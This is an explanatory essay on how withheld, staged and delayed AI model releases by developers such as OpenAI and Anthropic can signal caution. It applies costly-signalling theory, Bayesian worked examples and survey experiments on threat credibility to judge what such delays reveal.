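# Withheld and staged AI model releases as signals of developer caution

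## Ways of holding back a model, and who is watching

A withheld release is a finished AI model that its developer keeps from the public, temporarily or permanently. The practice drew wide attention in 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a text generator called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. Other developers have since withheld models, citing safety. Each time, outsiders have to judge what the decision shows about the company, although few of them can try the model and none were present when the company decided.

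That depends partly on what the company is holding back, because people use "not releasing a model" for at least six different acts.

### Six forms of restraint

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, for example smaller versions first, with time between steps to watch for harm. GPT-2 is the standard example. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company first released a much smaller version and kept back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size). The gaps between stages were meant to give people time to study each version and discuss its effects.

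Restricted access means giving a model only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. A developer can still earn income from a restricted model. Anthropic offered these users up to $100 million in free usage and set a price for usage beyond that.

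A delayed launch is simpler. The developer sets a release date and then moves it. In July 2025, OpenAI was a week from releasing a model that anyone could download when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests and had no new date. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), overstated the delay. The model came out on August 5, less than four weeks after Altman's announcement (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

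Some models never reach the public. The AI company DeepMind announced a language model called Gopher but kept it closed to outsiders. Observers can distinguish this from a long delay only in hindsight. A harder case is a model that a developer finishes without anyone outside learning that it exists. That restraint may be sincere, but observers can learn nothing from it until somebody discloses it.

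A developer can also release a model with some abilities blocked. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and redirect them to a weaker model. Selected users got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the blocks removed. Anthropic reported that the blocks were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had accepted overly broad blocks so that it could release Fable sooner. This is the mildest form of restraint on the list because the developer used safeguards instead of waiting.

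The last form is a delay in training, which is not strictly a withheld release because no finished model exists yet. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.) The news article *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) blurred the difference by describing a pause in release in one paragraph and a delay in training in another. A withheld release deprives customers of a model they could use today, while a training delay affects them only some months later, and only if the company doesn't make up the time elsewhere.

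Pauses in training also happen for different reasons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training that summer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the November delay. A company may have little choice but to stop after an accident, so an unforced pause is potentially better evidence of caution, if the account of it is true.

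Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made an early attempt to classify these choices. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available to programmers through an interface, downloadable, and fully open. The scheme is based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022, and parts of it are out of date. It has no level for a training delay because it covers only systems that already exist, and the pairing of Fable 5 with Mythos 5 puts one model at two levels at once. Solaiman revised the scheme in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), arguing that a model can be open and still useless to people who lack the hardware to run it, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach enormous numbers of people, including dangerous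 ones.

### Publishing weights and serving a model

The stakes of a release depend heavily on how the model reaches its users. A developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model. Or the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer users' requests over the internet.

Publishing weights is irreversible. Altman gave this as the reason for care when he delayed the 2025 model, and Gizmodo quoted him as saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, explained the high standard by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can retire a model it hosts, but not copies on other people's computers. Solaiman noted in 2023 that misuse of a downloaded model is also hard to track, and that users can remove its safety controls.

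A developer can withdraw hosted access after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access returned on July 1 with a new classifier in place, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

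Switching a model off does not undo what users have already done with it. An attacker who used it to find a software flaw on the first day still knows about the flaw. Restrictions can also fail. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them within 12 days.

Caution explains a delay before releasing weights fairly easily, because that is the developer's last chance to act on anything the tests find. When a developer serves the model itself, outsiders may reasonably ask why it doesn't launch the model, monitor its use and switch it off if problems appear. Caution explains that delay only if serious harm could happen before the developer switched the model off. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for holding back Mythos Preview, saying that defenders needed time to fix their software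 before attackers had similar tools.

Keeping weights private is weak evidence of caution by itself, because a company that sells access to a model has a strong commercial reason not to give the model away. Solaiman notes that developers withhold parts of a system to protect intellectual property and stay ahead of competitors, as well as to prevent misuse. Her timelines show large companies closing most of their more powerful language models after 2019.

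### The audiences

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, observed that one public act can mean different things to different receivers, including AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators. Investors and the general public are also receivers.

Rival developers want to know how good the withheld model is and whether its maker will really wait. The second question is pressing because the labs face what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off slowing down together but each gains by carrying on alone. A rival that doubts the maker will wait has a reason to speed up.

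Governments want to know whether they can trust a company to police itself and whether its model threatens national security, and the company may not like their conclusion. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition until officials believed it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported his argument alongside two rival accounts. Officials had told Anthropic that they acted because of a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards, and some observers saw the restriction as part of the administration's long quarrel with the company. Girnus's explanation is therefore a guess, but any developer that advertises danger runs the risk he described.

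Customers mostly want to know when they can use the model and whether it will stay available, though not all of them resent waiting. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview, thought the security risks were credible and that extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade for the delay.

Investors want to know what restraint will cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November 2026 announcement. Nolan also reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend, so the rise may reflect those rumours as well as an expectation that the delay would cost very little.

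Staff and recruits want to know whether an employer means what it says about its mission, and companies know this. OpenAI ended its 2019 announcement about GPT-2 by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and did so again when it published the full model. Amodei (2026) was more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. On this account, a visible act of caution both attracts recruits and puts pressure on rivals. The company therefore benefits at least somewhat from being cautious, which makes its motive hard to judge.

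The public wants to know whether it is in danger and whether to demand new laws. Anthropic's safety practices have not reassured everyone. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

### Why a company's word carries little weight

These audiences can't find out whether a company is careful by asking it, because a careless company would also say yes. Rosenstock wrote that statements of commitment "do not and cannot on their own serve as signals of ethical intent", because outsiders cannot detect intentions and an honest firm uses the same words as one that only sounds honest. She added that the people who write such a statement may believe all of it and still predict their company's behavior poorly, since the company also faces market pressure.

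So Amodei's claim in the same essay that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission needs testing, as any chief executive's would. It is at least the right kind of claim, because it specifies a sacrifice. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that "Talk is cheap", but that a pledge deserves attention when the speaker would lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down. The theory behind this idea, costly signalling, needs a separate discussion.

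Anthropic conceded much of this in June 2026, when it proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI development and said that the leading labs would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) that September, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

The company's critics deserve the same skepticism, because they cannot see its intentions either. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has called Anthropic's safety image a "veneer" that it used for marketing. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read its safety messages as a narrative that strengthens its market position. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the June proposal was a genuine call to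 slow down. They may be right, but a company might be careful even if it profits from appearing so.

### Four cases and three explanations

Four episodes supply most of the evidence:

- February to November 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 and publishes it in stages, the last of them on November 5, a date given by The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).
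- 2022: Anthropic has an early version of its chatbot Claude and does not launch it.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.
- November 2026: Anthropic delays the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Each of them has three possible explanations. The first is caution, meaning that the developer believed release could do harm and gave up profit to avoid it.

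Another possible motive is publicity. A model too dangerous to publish makes a better story than one anybody can try, and people have suspected this motive since developers began withholding models. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the day after the GPT-2 announcement that many language researchers saw no motive for it except media attention. Six months later, the field was still divided over whether withholding the model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

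The remaining explanation is that the developer had little to lose by waiting. Its product may have been unfinished, or it may have lacked the computers to serve the model to everyone who wanted it. Such shortages affect even models that a company is eager to sell. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told subscribers that it would remove the model from their plans after two weeks unless it had spare capacity. A developer can worry about a model, welcome the publicity and be short of computers at the same time, so evidence for one of these reasons does not rule out the others.

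## When a costly act reveals a developer's motives

The theory of costly signals grew out of a problem in hiring. An employer can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, and an applicant's claims are no more reliable than an AI company's. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, works out when an employer can learn this from something visible, such as the applicant's education. Spence argued that education distinguishes good workers from bad ones only if it costs good workers less to get. If it cost everyone the same, everyone facing the same pay scale would get the same amount, and employers would learn nothing from it.

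Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by getting the education, so does better to skip it and take 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with the education, which is more than the 1 available without it, so chooses to get it. The employers are therefore right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even though in this example studying makes nobody better at the job.

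Economists use "type" to mean the sender's hidden trait, which observers want to learn. In the outcome above, the types separate because only one of them sends the signal, whereas they pool when both send it. Suppose the two groups are the same size and employers ask for only 0.4 units, paying the average value of 1.5 to anyone who has them. Even the less productive workers now gain by studying, since 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Everybody studies, so employers learn nothing from the qualification, but they continue to require it.

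Spence gave Big Think a more everyday example, a lover who sits in the cold outside the other person's house for a couple of nights. The nights are just as cold for somebody who isn't in love, but that person has much less reason to sit through them. AI developers are more like the lover than the student. Two companies that delay the same model might lose the same sales and differ only in how much they care about what the delay prevents.

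### The cost to a developer that doesn't care

A delay is a costly signal of caution if an incautious developer, one that would not give up profit to avoid harm, would find it too expensive to copy. Delaying must therefore cost the incautious developer more, on balance, than it costs the cautious one.

A costly act reveals a developer's motives only if a careless developer would not have done the same. If a company gives up a billion dollars in sales and a careless company would have done so for the attention, observers can't tell the two apart. Yoder (2026) makes the general point in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states convince each other of their intentions. A signal is credible because of the net cost, after any benefits, to "a hypothetical dishonest sender", and the honest sender need not bear any cost.

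A costly act reveals a company's motives through how much a company indifferent to harm would have lost by doing the same thing. Critics and defenders of AI companies tend to argue about how much the company really sacrificed, but that matters only as a guide to what an indifferent company would have lost. The company need not have meant to send a message. Spence noted that a student need not think of education as signalling, and observers can similarly interpret a developer's delay even if its only purpose was to prevent harm.

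The condition on cost applies whether the sender bears the cost at once, later or only if it breaks a promise, and it has to hold by a wide enough margin. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explained Spence's share of that year's economics prize, signalling succeeds only if the cost differs "sufficiently" among senders. Spence showed why with his two groups of workers. If they could choose only one unit of education or three, one would cost too little to deter the less productive workers, and three would cost too much for anyone. A developer may also have only options that cost too little or too much. Even a careless company can easily bear a delay of a few days, while never releasing the model might ruin a careful one.

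### How much a delay should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of caution after a delay = odds before × (chance that a cautious developer delays ÷ chance that an incautious developer delays)

Suppose an observer initially thinks a developer has a 0.4 chance of being cautious, or odds of 2 to 3. If cautious developers are six times as likely to delay as incautious ones, a delay raises the odds to 2/3 × 6, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. If both types are equally likely to delay, the probability stays at 0.4.

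But the second number in the brackets can change, because incautious developers can see how observers react to delays and will copy the practice if it benefits them. A worked example shows how often they would do so.

Keep the starting chance of caution at 0.4. If observers come to believe with probability *q* that a developer is cautious, that belief is worth 50*q* to the developer, through easier recruitment, friendlier regulators and so on. A cautious developer values the harm that a delay avoids at 60, and an incautious one at 0. Delay costs either type *L* in forgone revenue, the income it would have earned by releasing the model when it could, and brings in *P* in publicity. Observers take a developer that releases at once to be incautious, and it gets 0. The payoffs from delaying are then:

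- cautious developer: 60 + 50*q* + *P* − *L*
- incautious developer: 50*q* + *P* − *L*

The units don't matter, though the reader can think of millions of dollars. In all four cases below, the cautious developer always delays.

| Case | Revenue lost, *L* | Publicity gained, *P* | How often an incautious developer delays | Belief after a delay, *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 80 | 0 | Never | 1 |
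| (b) | 80 | 40 | One time in six | 0.8 |
| (c) | 30 | 0 | Four times in nine | 0.6 |
| (d) | 30 | 40 | Always | 0.4 |

In case (a), suppose observers treat a delay as proof of caution, so that *q* = 1. An incautious developer would get 50 + 0 − 80 = −30 by delaying, so it releases at once. A cautious developer would get 60 + 50 + 0 − 80 = 30, so it delays. The types separate because only the cautious developer delays, and observers are right to treat the delay as proof. The cautious developer values the avoided harm (60) at less than the lost revenue (80), and delays only because a reputation for caution makes up the difference.

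Publicity worth 40 changes this in case (b). If observers still treated a delay as proof, an incautious developer would get 50 + 40 − 80 = 10 by copying, so all of them would copy. But if all of them copied, a delay would carry no information, belief would drop back to 0.4, and copying would yield 20 + 40 − 80 = −20. Neither extreme can last. The rate of copying settles where an incautious developer gains nothing either way:

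50*q* + 40 − 80 = 0, so *q* = 0.8

A belief of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The odds started at 2 to 3, so cautious developers must be six times as likely to delay as incautious ones (4 ÷ (2/3) = 6). Cautious developers always delay, so incautious ones delay one time in six. Economists call this partial pooling. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) finds the same mechanism in a model of people who use AI to produce work meant to show their ability. When fewer low-ability people send the signal, observers think better of everyone who sends it, which keeps it worthwhile for the few low-ability people who still do.

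In case (c) there is no publicity, but the developer has little revenue to lose. The break-even condition is 50*q* − 30 = 0, so *q* = 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2. Cautious developers must then be 9/4 times as likely to delay as incautious ones (3/2 ÷ 2/3), so incautious developers delay 4/9 of the time.

In case (d) the incautious developer also delays, because the publicity alone is worth more to it than the lost sales. It would delay even if every observer were certain that it was incautious. Since both types always delay, observers learn nothing from a delay and their belief stays at 0.4. The incautious developer's payoff from delaying is then 20 + 40 − 30 = 30.

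Only the difference between *L* and *P*, the net cost of delay, matters to an incautious developer. With these numbers, a delay proves caution if its net cost is above 50 and is worthless as evidence if its net cost is below 20. In between, an observer's belief that the developer is cautious, after seeing a delay, equals the net cost divided by 50. A developer that lost 80 in revenue but gained 70 in publicity would therefore have shown nothing. Above 110, even a cautious developer releases at once, because the harm avoided and the reputation gained are together worth only 60 + 50. Rosenstock raises this worry about AI companies, writing that expensive signals "might be incompatible with competitive success".

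Once the net cost passes 50, a more expensive delay is no stronger evidence of the developer's motives. Spence made the same observation about education, where raising the requirement uses up resources without sorting workers any better. A longer delay may still be desirable if it prevents more harm.

### What the publicity and little-to-lose objections establish

Case (b) puts numbers on the publicity objection, and case (c) does the same for the objection that the developer had little to lose by waiting. Either one weakens the signal, but in this example it takes both to eliminate it. A sceptic who shows that a company enjoyed the attention gives a reason to lower one's estimate, but to dismiss the signal they must also show that the attention was worth roughly as much as the sales.

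Spence allowed for side benefits of this kind. Education may be enjoyable or bring social status, and he added these benefits to the wage it earns. He also warned that when the reward for a signal is too large relative to its cost, everyone invests in it and it may no longer distinguish between them.

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole developed a fuller theory of why rewards make good deeds weaker evidence of generosity. In their model, people act from a mixture of generosity, desire for material reward and concern for their image, and observers see only the act. A reward makes observers less sure that generosity was the reason. Publicity encourages good deeds by making them more visible, but if some people care about their image much more than others do, observers start to suspect that a visible good deed was done for show. Bénabou and Tirole note that people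 widely consider anonymous donations the most admirable kind, and that these typically make up less than 1% of donations.

They also find that rewards can reverse a signal, so that observers think worse of someone for doing a good deed. That can't happen in the worked example, where the cautious developer always has an extra 60 reasons to delay and is at least as likely to delay as the incautious one. Publicity in that example can lower the belief that the developer is cautious to 0.4, but no further. A critic who says that a delay is evidence of carelessness is making a stronger claim than one who says it is no evidence of caution. The stronger claim requires incautious developers to delay more often than cautious ones, perhaps because they value attention more, and the critic needs to argue for that separately.

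The model also implies that if a delay raises an observer's opinion of one company, a prompt release of a similar AI model must lower that observer's opinion of another. It is therefore inconsistent to praise delays and draw no conclusion from their absence. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) sets out the standard result behind this: averaged over everything a sender might do, a rational observer's belief afterwards must equal the belief beforehand. In case (b), half of all developers delay (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). Observers put the chance of caution at 0.8 for that half and at 0 for the rest, which averages to their initial 0.4.

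### Whether outsiders can see a delay and estimate its price

All of this assumes that observers can see the act, but with a withheld model they often see only an announcement. Rosenstock suggests asking how hard it would be to send a given signal without performing the associated action, a property she calls fakeability. For example, a company can announce that it is holding back a finished model when in fact the model still has bugs.

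Accidental delays weaken the signal even if nobody lies. In case (a), a delay would otherwise prove that the developer is cautious. But if one in three incautious developers is late for engineering reasons that look the same from outside, cautious developers are only three times as likely to delay as incautious ones. After a delay, the odds that the developer is cautious are then 2/3 × 3 = 2, so belief is 0.67 instead of 1.

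Observers must also be willing to read a delay as a sign of caution. Little notes that the basic signalling model always has another stable outcome, in which nobody sends the signal and observers would ignore it. The same can happen in case (a) if observers don't think badly of developers that release at once. When both types release at once, observers learn nothing, and each developer gets 0.4 × 50 = 20. A cautious developer that delayed instead would get 60 + 50*q* − 80, which is more than 20 only if *q* is above 0.8. If it expects a cynical audience, it releases at once too. This cynicism would be mistaken, since an incautious developer would lose money by delaying whatever anyone thought of it. But audiences do make such mistakes, and CSET warns that costly signals can be noisy and confuse some recipients.

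Estimating *L* and *P* is harder than observing the delay. Forgone revenue can't be observed directly, and few outsiders know the company's costs, order book or spare computing capacity. Publicity has no market price. The relevant values are also those the company expected when it made the decision, which may be quite different from the actual ones.

A small error in estimating the net cost of a delay can change what an observer concludes from it. A delay is worthless as evidence at a net cost of 20 and conclusive at 50, so an observer who is wrong by 30 can mistake worthless evidence for conclusive evidence, or the reverse. Suppose an observer can't tell whether a developer is in case (a) or case (d), and thinks the two equally likely for developers of either type. Cautious developers delay in both cases and incautious ones only in case (d), so cautious developers are twice as likely to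 delay. After a delay, the odds that the developer is cautious are therefore 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is a probability of about 0.57. Averaging the beliefs for the two cases, 1 and 0.4, gives 0.7, which is too high because the delay is itself evidence that the net cost was low.

The example also assumes that both types value a good reputation equally, at 50. If an incautious developer valued it at 100, perhaps because it was about to sell shares, copying would begin even in case (a). The break-even condition would be 100*q* − 80 = 0, and belief after a delay would be 0.8, the same as with 40 in publicity. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study a more general version of this problem, in which people differ both in how they would naturally behave and in how easily they can exaggerate it. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to exaggerate and less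 about their natural behavior. Adding new observers can leave existing ones with less information. On that account, the more that investors, recruits and governments reward AI companies for holding back models, the less any of them may learn from it.

Spence's employers hired people, found out how productive they were, and corrected their beliefs before the next round of hiring. Outsiders rarely discover whether an AI developer that delayed a model was really cautious, so a wrong reading of delays can go uncorrected for years. But Spence's job seekers were numerous and entered the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. The few leading AI developers release models often, which gives observers a record to compare with each new announcement.

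### Whether caution is a single trait

The example sorts developers into two types, but real companies may be careful about some things and reckless about others. Spence saw the equivalent problem in hiring, where the cost of a signal may be linked to one kind of ability but not another, so a qualification can be informative for some jobs but not others.

Fear of lawsuits is one motive that looks like caution. Suppose that in case (a), where there is no publicity, releasing the model would expose even an incautious developer to 40 in legal claims that a delay would avoid. Its gain from delaying instead of releasing is then 50*q* + 40 − 80, the same as in case (b), because avoiding the claims adds as much to the gain as favorable publicity did there. Belief after a delay therefore falls from 1 to 0.8.

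Some observers, such as a regulator that wants dangerous models held back, may not mind if a company withholds a model only to avoid being sued, as long as lawsuits remain a threat. The motive matters once that threat goes away, for instance because the law changes or because the people at risk live somewhere they can't sue. A developer that only wanted to avoid liability would then release the model, surprising observers who had thought it was cautious.

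A developer may also sincerely fear one kind of misuse and have no strong views on the rest. Suppose a delay proves, as in case (a), that a company would give up profit to prevent cyberattacks. If only half of such companies take the same care over biological weapons or losing control of their own systems, the chance that this company is cautious in the broader sense is still only 0.5. Yoder finds a similar ambiguity between states. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and some of these aims threaten the United States much more than others.

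Observers can narrow down a developer's motives by looking for delays that only some motives would explain. A company worried only about lawsuits has no reason to hold back a model if the likely victims could never trace the harm to the company, and a company worried only about hacking has no reason to hold back a model that is poor at hacking. Delaying such a model is therefore evidence of another motive, whereas a delay that fits every suspected motive doesn't help observers distinguish between them.

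## Four kinds of signalling cost and how people respond to them

A developer that expects to lose $50 million in sales over the next six months by withholding a model can avoid most of that loss by launching it next week. A developer that has already spent $50 million on safety tests can't get the money back, though the two may look equally committed. Political scientists who study how governments make threats believable have explained why this difference matters.

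In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking.

A sunk cost is money that a leader spends when making a threat and can't recover. It makes the threat more believable only because a bluffer would have been less willing to spend the money. It gives the leader no new reason to fight, because the money is gone either way. Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment that they will be penalized for breaking. A leader who means to carry out the threat expects to lose nothing by this. The penalty also gives the leader a new reason not to back down, which makes the threat more believable whatever the leader originally intended.

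In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though that makes war more likely. The reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models does not always work in real crises, which Fearon noted as a puzzle. In a rival theory, Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, predicts that determined states won't bother to sink costs or make commitments that would be costly to break.

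### Two more kinds of cost

Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on keeping its word. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, treated these as separate questions, which gives four kinds of cost instead of two. An installment cost is one that the sender will pay in the future, whatever others do. A reducible cost is one that the sender pays at once but gets back, in part or whole, by keeping its word. Each kind has a counterpart in decisions about AI models:

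| | The cost is the same whether or not the developer keeps its word | The cost depends on whether the developer keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer pays now** | Sunk cost: money spent on safety tests | Reducible cost: safeguards that pay off at a later launch |
| **The developer pays later** | Installment cost: revenue lost month by month during a delay | Tied hands: a published condition for release |

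Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview was a sunk cost. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing the model and its tests, when it announced the model. Anthropic had already spent the money on that work and could not recover it by staying out of the public market.

Forgone revenue is an installment cost because the developer loses it gradually. CSET placed Anthropic's 2022 delay of Claude in this category. A published release condition ties the developer's hands if someone would notice a breach and punish the company for it.

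Reducible costs are less intuitive. Quek gives the example of someone who packs before threatening to move out. The packing is wasted if they stay, but they would have had to do it anyway if they left. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated families from its base at Guantanamo. The evacuation did little to help it win a war, but it reduced the losses it would suffer in one and so made its threat more believable.

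An AI developer might similarly promise to launch a model only with protection against misuse, then start building that protection. It would recover the expense by selling the protected model, though perhaps not all of it, because safeguards can make a product worse. When Claude Fable 5 returned to the public in July 2026, some routine coding and debugging requests went to a weaker model, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Fable 6*.

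A reducible cost can make a particular promise believable without showing that the developer is cautious. A company that expects to recover everything it spends on safeguards has given up no profit. Its spending is a reason to expect it to launch with those safeguards, but is little evidence of what it would do if safeguards were unprofitable.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek puts the upkeep of one NATO base at about $260 million a year. Yoder reports that Altman and Quek (2024) found reducible costs to be far more common between states than purely sunk ones. The cost of safety testing may also be partly reducible, if the results help the developer launch the model later. To estimate what a delay cost, an observer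 therefore needs to know which expenses the company expects to recover.

### Quek's experiments

Quek tested how people respond to each kind of cost. On December 5 and 6, 2017, 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, read about a dispute between two fictional countries. Country X threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a piece of territory. Quek randomly assigned each participant to one kind of cost and one level of it (0, 2 or 10, on a scale from 0 for costless to 10 for extremely costly), which made twelve groups of roughly 140 people.

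The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* gives the wording. In the sunk-cost version, X has paid the cost and cannot recover it. In the tied-hands version, X will pay only if it fails to carry out the threat. In the installment version, X will pay over time and cannot recover the money, and in the reducible version, X has paid but gets the full value back if it carries out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were:

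| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 (p < 0.001) |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 (p = 0.035) |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (p = 0.147) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 (p < 0.001) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the cost had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. By that standard, a high cost made the threat more believable than no cost did in every version except the installment one. Quek nevertheless concludes that all four kinds can improve credibility when the cost is high. For installment costs, the evidence for this is the comparison between costs of 2 and 10 (p = 0.040). The groups were too small to show whether installment costs, with an effect of 0.35, work less well than tied hands,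 with an effect of 0.46.

A cost of 2 raised credibility only when it was reducible. For the other three kinds, the average rating was slightly lower than for a costless threat, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Quek sees this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. Participants had seen the whole scale, so they knew X could have paid more.

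The success of small reducible costs is less impressive than it looks. With a tied-hands cost of 10, X loses nothing by going to war and 10 by backing down. With a reducible cost of 10, X pays 10 and gets it back if it goes to war, so its losses are the same. Participants rated these threats almost identically, at 4.91 and 4.95. At a cost of 2, the ratings were also close, at 4.18 and 4.04.

The large difference is at a cost of 0. With either threat, X then loses nothing whatever it does, yet participants rated the tied-hands threat 4.45 and the reducible one 3.11. Reducible costs may therefore appear to work better mainly because the costless reducible threat was so unconvincing. Quek conjectures that people find the prospect of recovering a cost especially persuasive, but that doesn't easily explain why reducible threats were no more credible than tied-hands ones at either positive cost.

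Quek compares ratings only within each experiment, which is safer because the wording stays the same. Still, ratings of a costless threat differ by 1.34 between two descriptions, more than they change when sunk, tied-hands or installment costs are raised from 0 to 10. How a company describes a delay may therefore influence its audience as much as the cost of the delay does.

In earlier experiments, people largely ignored a sunk cost. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports experiments in which some participants sent threats and others decided whether to give way, with money at stake. Senders whom Quek had randomly made more determined were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had sunk a cost. About half gave way even to a threat that cost nothing (51% online and 56% in a laboratory with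 participants from MIT). The sunk cost was only 2 on the ten-point scale, but in theory that was enough to separate determined senders from the rest, so receivers should have treated it as proof of determination.

Other audiences have been more responsive. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how determined a country seemed to members of Israel's parliament and to the public. How credible the politicians found the signals depended on their general views about foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Attitudes to AI companies may similarly affect how investors, regulators and protesters interpret the same delay.

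### Why an announced delay may need a commitment

When a developer announces a six-month delay, it has borne almost none of the cost yet. Quek distinguishes installment costs that the sender can escape from those it cannot. For example, an installation that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain commits its owner to years of upkeep. If the sender can escape the costs, observers have to guess whether it will, and Quek argues that the sender may need to tie its hands as well. A delayed release usually has this problem, because the developer can end the delay at any time by launching the model.

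In case (a) of the worked example about costly signals, a delay cost 80 in lost revenue and a reputation for caution was worth at most 50, so an incautious developer would not copy the delay. Now suppose the developer loses the 80 over eight months, at 10 a month, but gets the full 50 as soon as it announces the delay, perhaps because it is selling shares that week. An incautious developer can then announce an eight-month delay, launch after one month and come out ahead by 50 − 10 = 40, so the announcement is no longer evidence of caution.

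A penalty for launching early would restore the signal only if it were greater than 50. Otherwise an incautious developer could announce the delay, collect the benefit and launch almost immediately. A published release condition might provide such a penalty, if breaking it would really hurt the company.

Observers could also give the developer no credit until six months have passed. Copying would then cost an incautious developer 60 and bring in only 50, so it wouldn't try. A cautious developer would still gain 30 by completing the delay. Each month's revenue becomes a sunk cost once the developer has lost it. So, unless something binds the developer to continue, outsiders should judge a delay mainly by how long it has lasted and give much less weight to the announced length.

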